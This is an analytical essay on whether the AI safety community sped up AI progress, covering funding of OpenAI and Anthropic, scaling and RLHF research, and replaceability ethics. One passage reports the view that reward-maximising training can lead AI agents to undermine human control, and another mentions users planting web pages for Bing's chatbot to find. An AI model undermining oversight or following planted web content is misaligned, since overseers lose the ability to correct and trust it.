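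Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged at its launch. But TechCrunch, a technology news site, later reported that donors had actually given about $133 million in total, which would make Open Philanthropy's share about 23%. Open Philanthropy had said that it was comfortable with the proportion of OpenAI's funding it was providing, but it may have been thinking of something much closer to 3%.

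In a 2023 podcast interview, Karnofsky conceded part of the charge. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done net harm by advancing and advertising AI, and he agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal. He still defended the grant, arguing in part that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. His colleague Alexander Berger had brought up a wider version of the charge in a 2021 interview, quoting the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of effective altruism's biggest effects had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't say whether he agreed, but he said he hadn't seen the movement grapple with it much.

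The most detailed defence of the grant to OpenAI came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who referred to the grant-makers as "we" and had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money earlier and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or that other donors would have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed things down.

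OpenAI already existed when it received the grant, so the grant can't have founded it, but careful critics don't rely on the claim that it did. One commenter pointed out that the grant should be judged against an OpenAI that had less money or had to accept worse terms. Another compared the funding to a lottery. If each experiment cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors, more money would buy more chances.

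The result depends heavily on how much money OpenAI is assumed to have had. If it had $103 million without the grant and $133 million with it, and spent all of it on experiments, the grant raised its chance of at least one success by about nine percentage points. If it could draw on the full $1 billion, the chance was almost 100% even without the grant. The figures are invented, but they show the importance of the defender's remark that OpenAI could in theory have called on its original pledges. He also rejected the lottery model, because while on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, he had seen investors put in money after much smaller successes.

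A few weeks after the grant, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) had already raised a difficulty for this defence by asking why OpenAI would give up a board seat if the money made little difference to it. Hoffman answered that OpenAI was getting endorsement as a safety project from the field's main funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The forum defender gave the more ordinary explanation that young organisations often give seats to large backers and want to be on good terms with them. He recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation with no pressure.

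Both explanations can be true, and nobody has measured the endorsement's effect. But it probably helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about AI, and the effect would have been larger because Open Philanthropy also funded so much of the rest of the field.

The benefits of the board seat are just as hard to establish. The defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that it's difficult to show what any board member changes. Another commenter recalled Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to good changes that she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. That may be so, but outsiders can't weigh benefits they aren't allowed to hear about, so these can't count for much against a grant whose size is public.

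### Anthropic

The community's part in the third company, Anthropic, is easier to establish. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jack Clark were among OpenAI's best-known safety-minded staff before they left with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei became its president. Some of its founders had belonged to the circle that connected Open Philanthropy with OpenAI in 2017.

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz among the other investors. In April 2022 it announced another $580 million, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was then effective altruism's most famous donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The announcements don't show why these people invested, since someone can buy shares in an AI company to make money as well as to influence it. Tallinn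 had paid for research on AI risk for years, which makes a safety motive more plausible in his case than the investment alone would.

Almost nobody replies by disputing these facts, and Anthropic's defenders mostly dispute the balance premise instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepts the contribution premise for all three companies. In comments quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he wrote that the community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding them and had probably had a large effect on when AGI would arrive. He said he would feel better about a world without any of the three, but was quite uncertain.

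The AI safety community helped found and fund each company to a different degree. It contributed most to Anthropic, whose founders and first large investors were members of the community. Community members inspired much of the fear that motivated OpenAI's founders, and later gave OpenAI a substantial gift. One of DeepMind's founders came from the community, which also provided a timely introduction.

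### The idea of AGI

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (tweet reproduced in Smoking Robot, *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023).

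Altman can speak for himself about the first claim. He had no part in the events behind the second, but Thiel and Legg's memories support it. The third is testimony from one of the few people who could know. Altman can't have meant that Yudkowsky advised him in person, because two months earlier Yudkowsky had told him that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Any influence must have come through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people. Altman also had something to gain from the remark. Yudkowsky was telling the public that companies like Altman's would kill everyone, and that warning loses some of its force if Yudkowsky helped to start Altman's company.

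The weakest part of Altman's tweet is the claim that Yudkowsky did more for AGI than anyone else. Altman offered no comparison, and it is hard to see how Yudkowsky's essays could have done more than, say, the Google researchers who in 2017 invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Later writers have repeated the tweet. Alton's Spectator article, *The end is nigh*, cites Altman's words about the decision to start OpenAI as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence, but adds no independent testimony.

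Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, went further in 2023 and called the people who warn of doom "the greatest accelerationists". He compared existential risk to Social Security. American voters tend to trust Democrats more on Social Security, so any mention of it helps the Democrats, even if a Republican has the better point. Cowen thinks talk of existential risk helps the national-security establishment in the same way. In his view, the more people discuss AI as a threat to humanity, the more influence soldiers and intelligence officials gain over AI, and they won't want to fall behind other countries. He suggested that people who wanted to slow AI might do better to worry about copyright and libel.

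In Marginal Revolution, Cowen offers this as a prediction and names no official whom the warnings brought in and no programme that grew because of them. He also welcomes the result and is glad that American security officials are not like regulators in Brussels, so he isn't accusing anyone of doing harm. His argument is an inference with little evidence as an account of the past, but it is stronger as advice. Ngo, who wants a different outcome, makes a similar point when he counts the effort to get the US government to take AGI seriously among the community's current mistakes. The Trump administration's behaviour in 2026 fits only half of the theory, because it treated AI as a contest with China but attacked the people warning about extinction instead of taking up their cause.

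Cowen also thinks that without AI progress, nobody would be interested in paying for AI safety. A reader of Ngo's sequence argued the converse, that once people notice how important AGI could be, some of them will race to build it. They may not believe it is dangerous, or they may think that winning the race is the best way to reduce the danger. If both are right, publicising the risk of AGI also draws attention to what people could gain by building it.

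But influence through ideas can be traced back indefinitely. Cowen himself hired Robin Hanson, and Yudkowsky wrote on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, before founding LessWrong, yet nobody seriously blames Cowen for OpenAI. Critics who count every introduction and essay as a contribution need a way to identify the important ones, and "got many of us interested" doesn't provide one.

### What Yudkowsky says about his part

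Yudkowsky has harshly condemned OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else the people involved in its launch had done in their lives was important by comparison. On Bankless he called it close to the worst possible way of doing anything. Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said that Musk's solution was then to put a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky objected because he expects that any safe way of using a powerful AI will involve limits on what it does, and that anyone who gets a copy will be able to remove them.

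He explained Musk's choice by saying that Musk's friends had called him a Luddite and that openness sounded like a way to make them stop. He gave no evidence for this, and the lawsuit documents give at least as much support to the explanation that Musk feared Google and DeepMind.

The people who heard Yudkowsky's warning and did the opposite deserve most of the blame, but blaming them doesn't rule out that he contributed. Ngo agrees that Musk and Altman are strongly culpable, and says he concentrates on the community because he thinks it can still be fixed. But if Altman's tweet is even partly true, Yudkowsky's warning helped bring about the company he condemns. Warning people of a real danger isn't wrong, even if their reaction causes harm, but anyone who does so should consider how people might react before giving another warning.

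In the same interview, Yudkowsky said he would give himself and MIRI credit for the world not walking into the danger completely blind. He also said that MIRI had mostly pursued lines of research that didn't work out, and that he expected the interview itself to do more harm than good, because listeners would rush off with clever ideas of their own. He added that "Don't make things worse" wasn't much of a message when you were pointing people at the field at all. This comes close to admitting that publicity about AGI can speed it up, though he was talking about 2023, not what he had done in 2010.

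Some people say Yudkowsky has admitted that his main achievement was helping to bring about the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The version of this claim that circulates on the forums seems to be based on half-remembered tweets. When one person repeated it, a commenter replied that if Yudkowsky had said this, he was wrong to regret it. The commenter had expected AGI to come out of finance or a company with no interest in safety, thought it "a clear win" that DeepMind and OpenAI led the field, and gave Yudkowsky the credit. This defence depends on Yudkowsky having contributed, since he can't take credit for a change he didn't help to cause.

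TIME (2023) reported that by April 2022 Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at 0% and announced a new mission for MIRI called "Death With Dignity". He dates his despair to 2015, the year OpenAI launched.

### Whether the community supported the companies

Another reply is that the community never supported the companies. When a critic argued that LessWrong had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and should have treated them as enemies, a defender answered that the forum's attitude to OpenAI had been mixed to negative. For example, Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, had written there that OpenAI would probably do net harm because it seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have destroyed, and another replied that it had clearly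 made the arms race worse.

The critic answered that he had meant "supported" literally, and that people can support something they have bad feelings about. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, Christiano worked at OpenAI, and a group of people from the community founded Anthropic. Even the discussion in which Pace complained about OpenAI helped the critic's case, because its top answer, by a former MIRI employee, said that people who take safety seriously should consider working there, especially on teams that clearly reduced risk.

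The defender seems to be right about opinion on one forum, but the critic is describing what people did, and the records of grants, investments and careers support him. The contribution premise is about actions, so the defender's point doesn't refute it, though it does count against a version of the charge in which the community cheered OpenAI on.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is an example of how support for an AI company could continue without enthusiasm. It grew out of effective altruism and advises people on how to do good through their work. In 2021, after Amodei and other safety researchers had left OpenAI, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the organisation's job board still prominently listed OpenAI jobs that had nothing to do with safety. 80,000 Hours chose which employers to list, and its readers came for advice on where they would do the most good,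 so a listing implied some support for the employer, though not an endorsement of everything it did.

The same writer asked why nobody was "freaking out" about the company. A commenter who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 gave part of the answer. He said that insiders with a bad impression felt unable to speak freely, and that those who had moved to a rival also had a conflict of interest. Some insiders may therefore have thought worse of the company than the mixed opinion on the forums suggested.

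## Safety research that made AI more capable

Many people who joined these companies because they feared AI did technical work, some of which ended up in products. If Ngo is right that these people led both the scaling of language models and the training of those models on human judgements, then the community contributed to the race through its research as well as through its money and introductions.

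### How scaling and human feedback work

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A number called the loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Amodei's team at OpenAI released a paper on scaling laws, for which they had trained many models of different sizes. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%.

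An investor could use this curve to estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it, which made expensive training runs less risky. The curve didn't show what new abilities the model would have or whether anyone would buy them. Ngo credits the paper with alerting academic researchers to the plausibility of AGI, but he doesn't name any investor it persuaded.

A good text predictor can still be a poor assistant. If someone asks it for the capital of Mongolia, it may produce four more quiz questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to fix this. OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. There are three steps:

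1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and paid labellers choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% for a gap of zero and about 73% for a gap of one.
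3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point, since it would otherwise find answers that score well but that people dislike.

Much of the argument about Paul Christiano's research is about how much the second and third steps add to the first.

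### Scaling at OpenAI

OpenAI's first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and justified this largely by saying it would help alignment research. He told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who supported the plan, told Mallaby that his colleagues had struggled to make language models obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Amodei later led the scaling of GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics chips. Alignment was probably not his only reason, since Ngo understands that he wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

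Few people outside this circle expected scaling to work so well. Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long unpublished document arguing for scaling. In 2019, Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, gave its safety team a talk predicting AGI in about six years. Ngo recalls that hardly anyone else there except Shane Legg was sympathetic. Both men expected AGI too soon. But people who took AGI seriously enough to fear it were also unusually likely to try to build it by scaling up existing models, which helps explain how such a small community could have had a large effect.

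Mallaby claims that Christiano favoured scaling up GPT-2. Christiano denies this, and Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI.

Ngo made the other claim, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. One commenter replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and senior author. He withdrew the claim, though he still found it odd that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes. Amodei still helped scale the models, but he may have worried more about speeding up other companies than Ngo had assumed.

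### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research and, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), contributed foundational work on RLHF. He recounted its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had first written about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI, he considered testing it with feedback from an algorithm, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. An early attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up.

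Irving joined that year and later built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over. The team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members began that work. Ryan Lowe ended up leading the effort, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano's account therefore traces an OpenAI product back to a safety team. He doesn't deny contributing to it, but he disputes how much difference it made.

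ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI since the beginning, was working on WebGPT by 2021. He was mainly a reinforcement learning researcher, but he had also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of practical research problems. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers him presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Someone from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable.

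A commenter on Ngo's post who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI remembered telling everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was obviously a bad one. Ngo doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch in terms of safety, or whether it tried to. Another commenter asked whether people who cared a lot about alignment were on that team. The only answer was that Leike, who had moved to OpenAI by then, had announced the product, but the questioner couldn't find the announcement. The evidence that safety researchers developed ChatGPT's methods is therefore better than the evidence that they decided to release it.

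### DeepMind and Anthropic

Before Irving arrived, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly trained agents in simulated worlds, and the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Demis Hassabis thought language had limited value to a system with no experience of the real world. Irving argued that people have that experience and have put much of what they learned from it into words. According to Mallaby, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving also knew, though he couldn't say so explicitly, that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2.

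In 2020 Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which its developers presented as a way to improve alignment. Ngo considers Sparrow important to the later development of Google's Gemini models. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

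Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning. He doubts they were sincere, because anyone frightened of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to pioneer RLHF. But someone could consistently fear reinforcement learning and still develop RLHF, since a model that learns mostly from human writing and then gets a little reinforcement learning could be safer than an agent that learns everything by pursuing rewards. Either way, Irving had helped a second company start building language models.

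The stated goal of Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, was to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that Anthropic was inventing such an assistant so that it would have something to align. The paper said that alignment work had been speculative or confined to narrow systems because nobody had general-purpose, highly capable AI to study, and that language models had changed this. This was a reasonable argument, since it is hard to study how an assistant misbehaves without having one. But the assistant was also a predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's main product, and the company soon followed it with a version trained by RLHF.

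Some broader evidence suggests that safety and capability are hard to separate. A researcher who worked on the study *Safetywashing* commented on Ngo's post that about half the safety benchmarks his group tested, including benchmarks of how well models match human preferences, were highly correlated with general capabilities. More capable models tended to score better on these benchmarks, but that doesn't show that work on them makes models more capable.

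Safety researchers made language models bigger and more useful, but they built on other people's inventions, such as Google's transformer. Radford's work at OpenAI on training a transformer to predict text had no connection to alignment either, according to someone in the discussion of Christiano's 2023 post, apparently Christiano himself.

### The InstructGPT comparison

The best-known evidence for the power of RLHF is that OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), and still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers.

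Ngo uses the first result against Christiano, who had written that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. Ngo describes the 175-billion-parameter model as already having had supervised fine-tuning, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, which hadn't. According to the paper, the two differ only because InstructGPT was trained on human data. That data included written examples as well as preferences, so the result shows that the whole procedure worked extremely well, but not how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Hassabis's comparison of Sparrow with what he called "raw networks" has the same limitation. The InstructGPT paper also reports a fairer comparison, in which labellers preferred models trained with RLHF to models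 of the same size that had only had supervised fine-tuning. That shows that RLHF improved the answers, but not how much it later contributed to ChatGPT's success with the public.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, raised a different objection. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on labellers' preferences, and labellers then judged the comparison, so the model may have learned their particular tastes. OpenAI had partly tested for this with labellers who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. But the new labellers were doing the same job for the same company, and may have shared some of those tastes.

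Ngo first said that the objection didn't change his point much. When a commenter asked why, he answered that a hundredfold difference in size had seemed large enough for his point to hold even if the difference were somewhat smaller, but that on reflection the objection might bring it "a long way down". He then argued instead that Christiano had not been candid enough, because he had helped to write a paper reporting an enormous effect from RLHF and less than a year later defended RLHF without discussing that result. The criticism is fair, although Christiano did link to the paper.

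### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He began from a view he had held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to train it to act in ways people rate highly. People, perhaps with help from other AIs, would rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people find consequences hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it.

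Before 2017, though, most researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to answer those mundane objections. He thought it would be hard to persuade people to study a speculative failure of RLHF while nobody had built it and existing models had plenty of ordinary faults. Building it would also show which of the predicted failures were real. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, needed the same methods. He also feared that an alignment community that avoided everything useful would never learn the engineering it needed to implement its own ideas.

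Some critics say that RLHF hides a model's faults and so discourages deeper solutions. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that a company that needs to fix a fault will try RLHF or a cruder patch long before it looks for a deep solution. Others think RLHF is more dangerous than simple imitation. Christiano thought this was probably false for equally useful models, but called it a complicated question.

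He answered the charge of acceleration by saying that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and companies had other tricks. He also said that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would turn against them. He added that slower progress at the time would have meant faster progress later.

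In the comments, he attributed ChatGPT's success to other causes. He said OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, whereas earlier models mainly served developers, and had made it easy to try. He added that the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

Much later, he added a footnote with figures he called wild guesses. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He accepted that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person, but didn't think that bringing forward the public's reaction to ChatGPT by a week did major harm.

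### Habryka's rebuttal

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka replied that he was "very confused" by this, because RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and the most successful AI product yet. He also argued that companies hadn't been about to adopt RLHF anyway. He said that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his case. He left out Sparrow, but a safety researcher from OpenAI had led that project too.

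Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a good deal between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that Schulman's team would have built something equally good without RLHF. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, so his case was poor evidence of what others would have done.

Two other OpenAI models allow a comparison closer to ChatGPT. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 added reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested "real but modest effects". One commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better, while another thought the newer model was roughly as good as ChatGPT. The two models may also have learned from different data, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference between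 them. Because the older model also depended on human ratings, some people count its method as a kind of RLHF. On that definition, the comparison leaves out part of what research on human feedback had contributed.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, gave some unhinged replies. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought that, if so, the next best method after RLHF had just produced a chatbot that was "economically unviable". Ngo's post states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, but in the 2023 discussion this was only Gwern's guess.

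Even if Gwern was right, Microsoft may have trained Sydney badly. One commenter noticed that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages for it to find. Another commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones. That would explain how Christiano could see a modest difference in ordinary tests while companies saw a large one when deciding what they could safely release.

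Habryka also estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano called this unreasonable and asked how much total investment there was. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. He thought the total varied by about half from year to year, and products caused about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would then have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount, which he found believable. Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and said he was probably happy to agree to an increase of 2% to 5%.

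He also corrected his own earlier argument that if every important event had an effect as large as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

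By the end, Christiano and Habryka were much closer than at the start. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone. He was more worried that Microsoft and Google had now joined the race and would make regulation harder, an effect these figures don't capture well.

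### Testing the defence

Ngo gives Christiano some credit for explaining himself in public, but calls the essay defensive and far below his usual standards. Ngo points out that the original version didn't mention ChatGPT. This is a serious omission in an essay on whether RLHF had sped up AI, though Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments.

Christiano may also have been less free to criticise OpenAI than readers knew. After he joined the board of its non-profit in September 2026, a reader of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* asked about the agreement that restricted what departing employees could say about the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard version, but disagreed with the reader's source about what it meant. He wasn't simply protecting the company, since he wrote in the 2023 discussion that one could reasonably consider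 the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

Christiano is fairly consistent in judging RLHF research against what would have happened without it, treating both its harm and its benefit as changes in timing. Habryka complained that for two years people had told him their work on RLHF mattered because it might not otherwise happen. Christiano said that he had always expected someone to do it, and that the benefit came from doing it earlier. When another commenter argued that work someone else would have done must be neutral, he replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." But he gives a figure only for the harm, so readers can't check whether the benefit was larger.

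Christiano addresses the size of the effect better than almost anyone else, even though he gave his main figures late and as guesses. But a capabilities researcher among the same 100 people could also say that he had brought AGI only a few days closer. If each of the 100 had sped up progress by 0.3%, together they would have sped it up by about 30%. A small effect is therefore an adequate defence for Christiano only if his research also had benefits that the capabilities researcher's lacked.

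He would change his mind if the whole approach of training AI on human judgements turned out to be unworkable. That, he wrote, would be a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits would be unreal. He didn't conclude this in his 2026 statement, but he now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophe in the very near term, partly because companies use reinforcement learning to make AI agents get as much reward as they can. He thinks recent incidents suggest that such training can lead agents to undermine human control. This is some evidence that the approach is unworkable, though he had always expected simple versions of RLHF to fail eventually.

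The fifth test concerns failed predictions. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but admitted in 2023 that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude, which he called a "big miscalculation". The error weakened his case for starting early, since researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He said he found this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, but he still stood behind the work. Ngo goes further and says that the "next thing" after RLHF never really came.

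It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted this. A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had liked the original RLHF paper. Another corrected this, saying Yudkowsky had praised a later paper on summarising text because its researchers had measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too hard. Ngo still found this surprising and said it might move him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time, which would weaken the charge that Christiano had shown poor judgement.

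Christiano thinks his critics are wrong to focus on RLHF. He wrote in 2023 that the big argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models. The evidence supports him. Amodei clearly led the scaling of language models at OpenAI, and Irving helped to start it at DeepMind, whereas RLHF's share of ChatGPT's success is still a matter of guesswork, even though OpenAI's tests show that labellers preferred models trained with it. Irving has since left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. Explaining the move, he wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

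## The reply that someone else would have done it

Safety-minded people plainly helped to scale up language models, but many of their defenders argue that somebody else would have done the same work. Sam Altman made a similar argument before OpenAI existed. In the 2015 email proposing the company to Elon Musk, he asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and answered, "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

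This reply depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing had you not. It can mean any of three things:

1. The same thing would have happened at the same time.
2. The same thing would have happened later.
3. Something different would have happened.

If a defender shows that the same thing would have happened at the same time anyway, the counterfactual premise is false and the net-harm charge fails. Showing only that it would have happened later concedes that the accused sped AI up, and the defender still has to say by how much. If something different would have happened, we need to know what, because another builder might have been more or less careful.

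Altman's email mixes these claims. He assumed that AI would arrive whatever he did, but he wanted to change who built it first, so he must have thought his company would make a difference. He asked whether anyone could stop AI, not whether anyone could delay it, and he gave no date by which Google would succeed. Hastening something inevitable can still do harm, which is easy to overlook when the only question is whether it can be stopped.

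Ngo uses the email as his central example of what he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". By this he means that people decide an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, then contribute so much that they help bring it about. One reader of his sequence objected that Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power and hadn't made a reasoning error. Even if that reader is right, Altman must have expected the argument to appeal to Musk, who feared AI.

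### Scientists, arms sellers and surgeons

The philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay). The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Defenders of British arms sales to apartheid South Africa made the same argument. If we accept this defence, we can condemn almost nothing, because somebody would always have been willing to work as a hired killer or a concentration camp guard.

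People who judge actions only by their consequences, as many effective altruists do, find the scientist's reply especially hard to answer. Kagan (2011) observes that consequentialists needn't worry much when harming one person produces the best overall result, because they accept that result. In the scientist's case, everyone agrees that the result is bad, but no single person seems to have made it worse.

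Glover still judges the scientist's choice by its consequences, but he includes the side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, whereas the next applicant probably wouldn't choose his work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle would also make weapons research a little less respectable and let the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, while accepting would lend it his good name. Ngo makes a similar point in *What just happened?*, arguing that people took Paul Christiano's thoughtfulness and successful predictions as evidence in favour of OpenAI's whole strategy. A less admired engineer could have done some of Christiano's research without giving OpenAI that endorsement.

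But side effects don't always settle the matter. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. So the reply is a better defense for junior staff than for the famous researchers who get most of the blame.

He also warns against treating small harms as zero. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch, and each bandit steals one person's lunch. The next week, they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice one missing bean, but the villagers still go without lunch. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. If faster AI progress is harmful, someone who brings AGI a few days closer has likewise done a few days' worth of that harm.

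The political theorist James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, discusses a more recent use of the reply. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin rather immaterial because the police could have bought it from the United States. But a new seller may drive down the price, so that the buyer ends up with more weapons. OpenAI's founders also added a competitor to a market rather than replacing one, since DeepMind carried on working after OpenAI opened.

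Christensen also recounts a thought experiment in which the reply is true but doesn't seem good enough. A soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller named Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but the philosopher Victor Tadros thinks it would surely be wrong for Jim to accept. Unlike Jim, AI researchers and many arms sellers don't intend anyone's death. Still, the comparison should trouble a researcher who says that his work had no effect except to earn him a salary.

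Effective altruists learned about replaceability largely through careers advice. 80,000 Hours asked its early readers to imagine a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned down the job, another surgeon would have performed many of them, so her taking the job saved fewer than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours stood by this argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) but warned readers not to use it to ignore the harm a job does. The argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks but not by how much, and someone who causes half of a great harm has still done a lot of harm.

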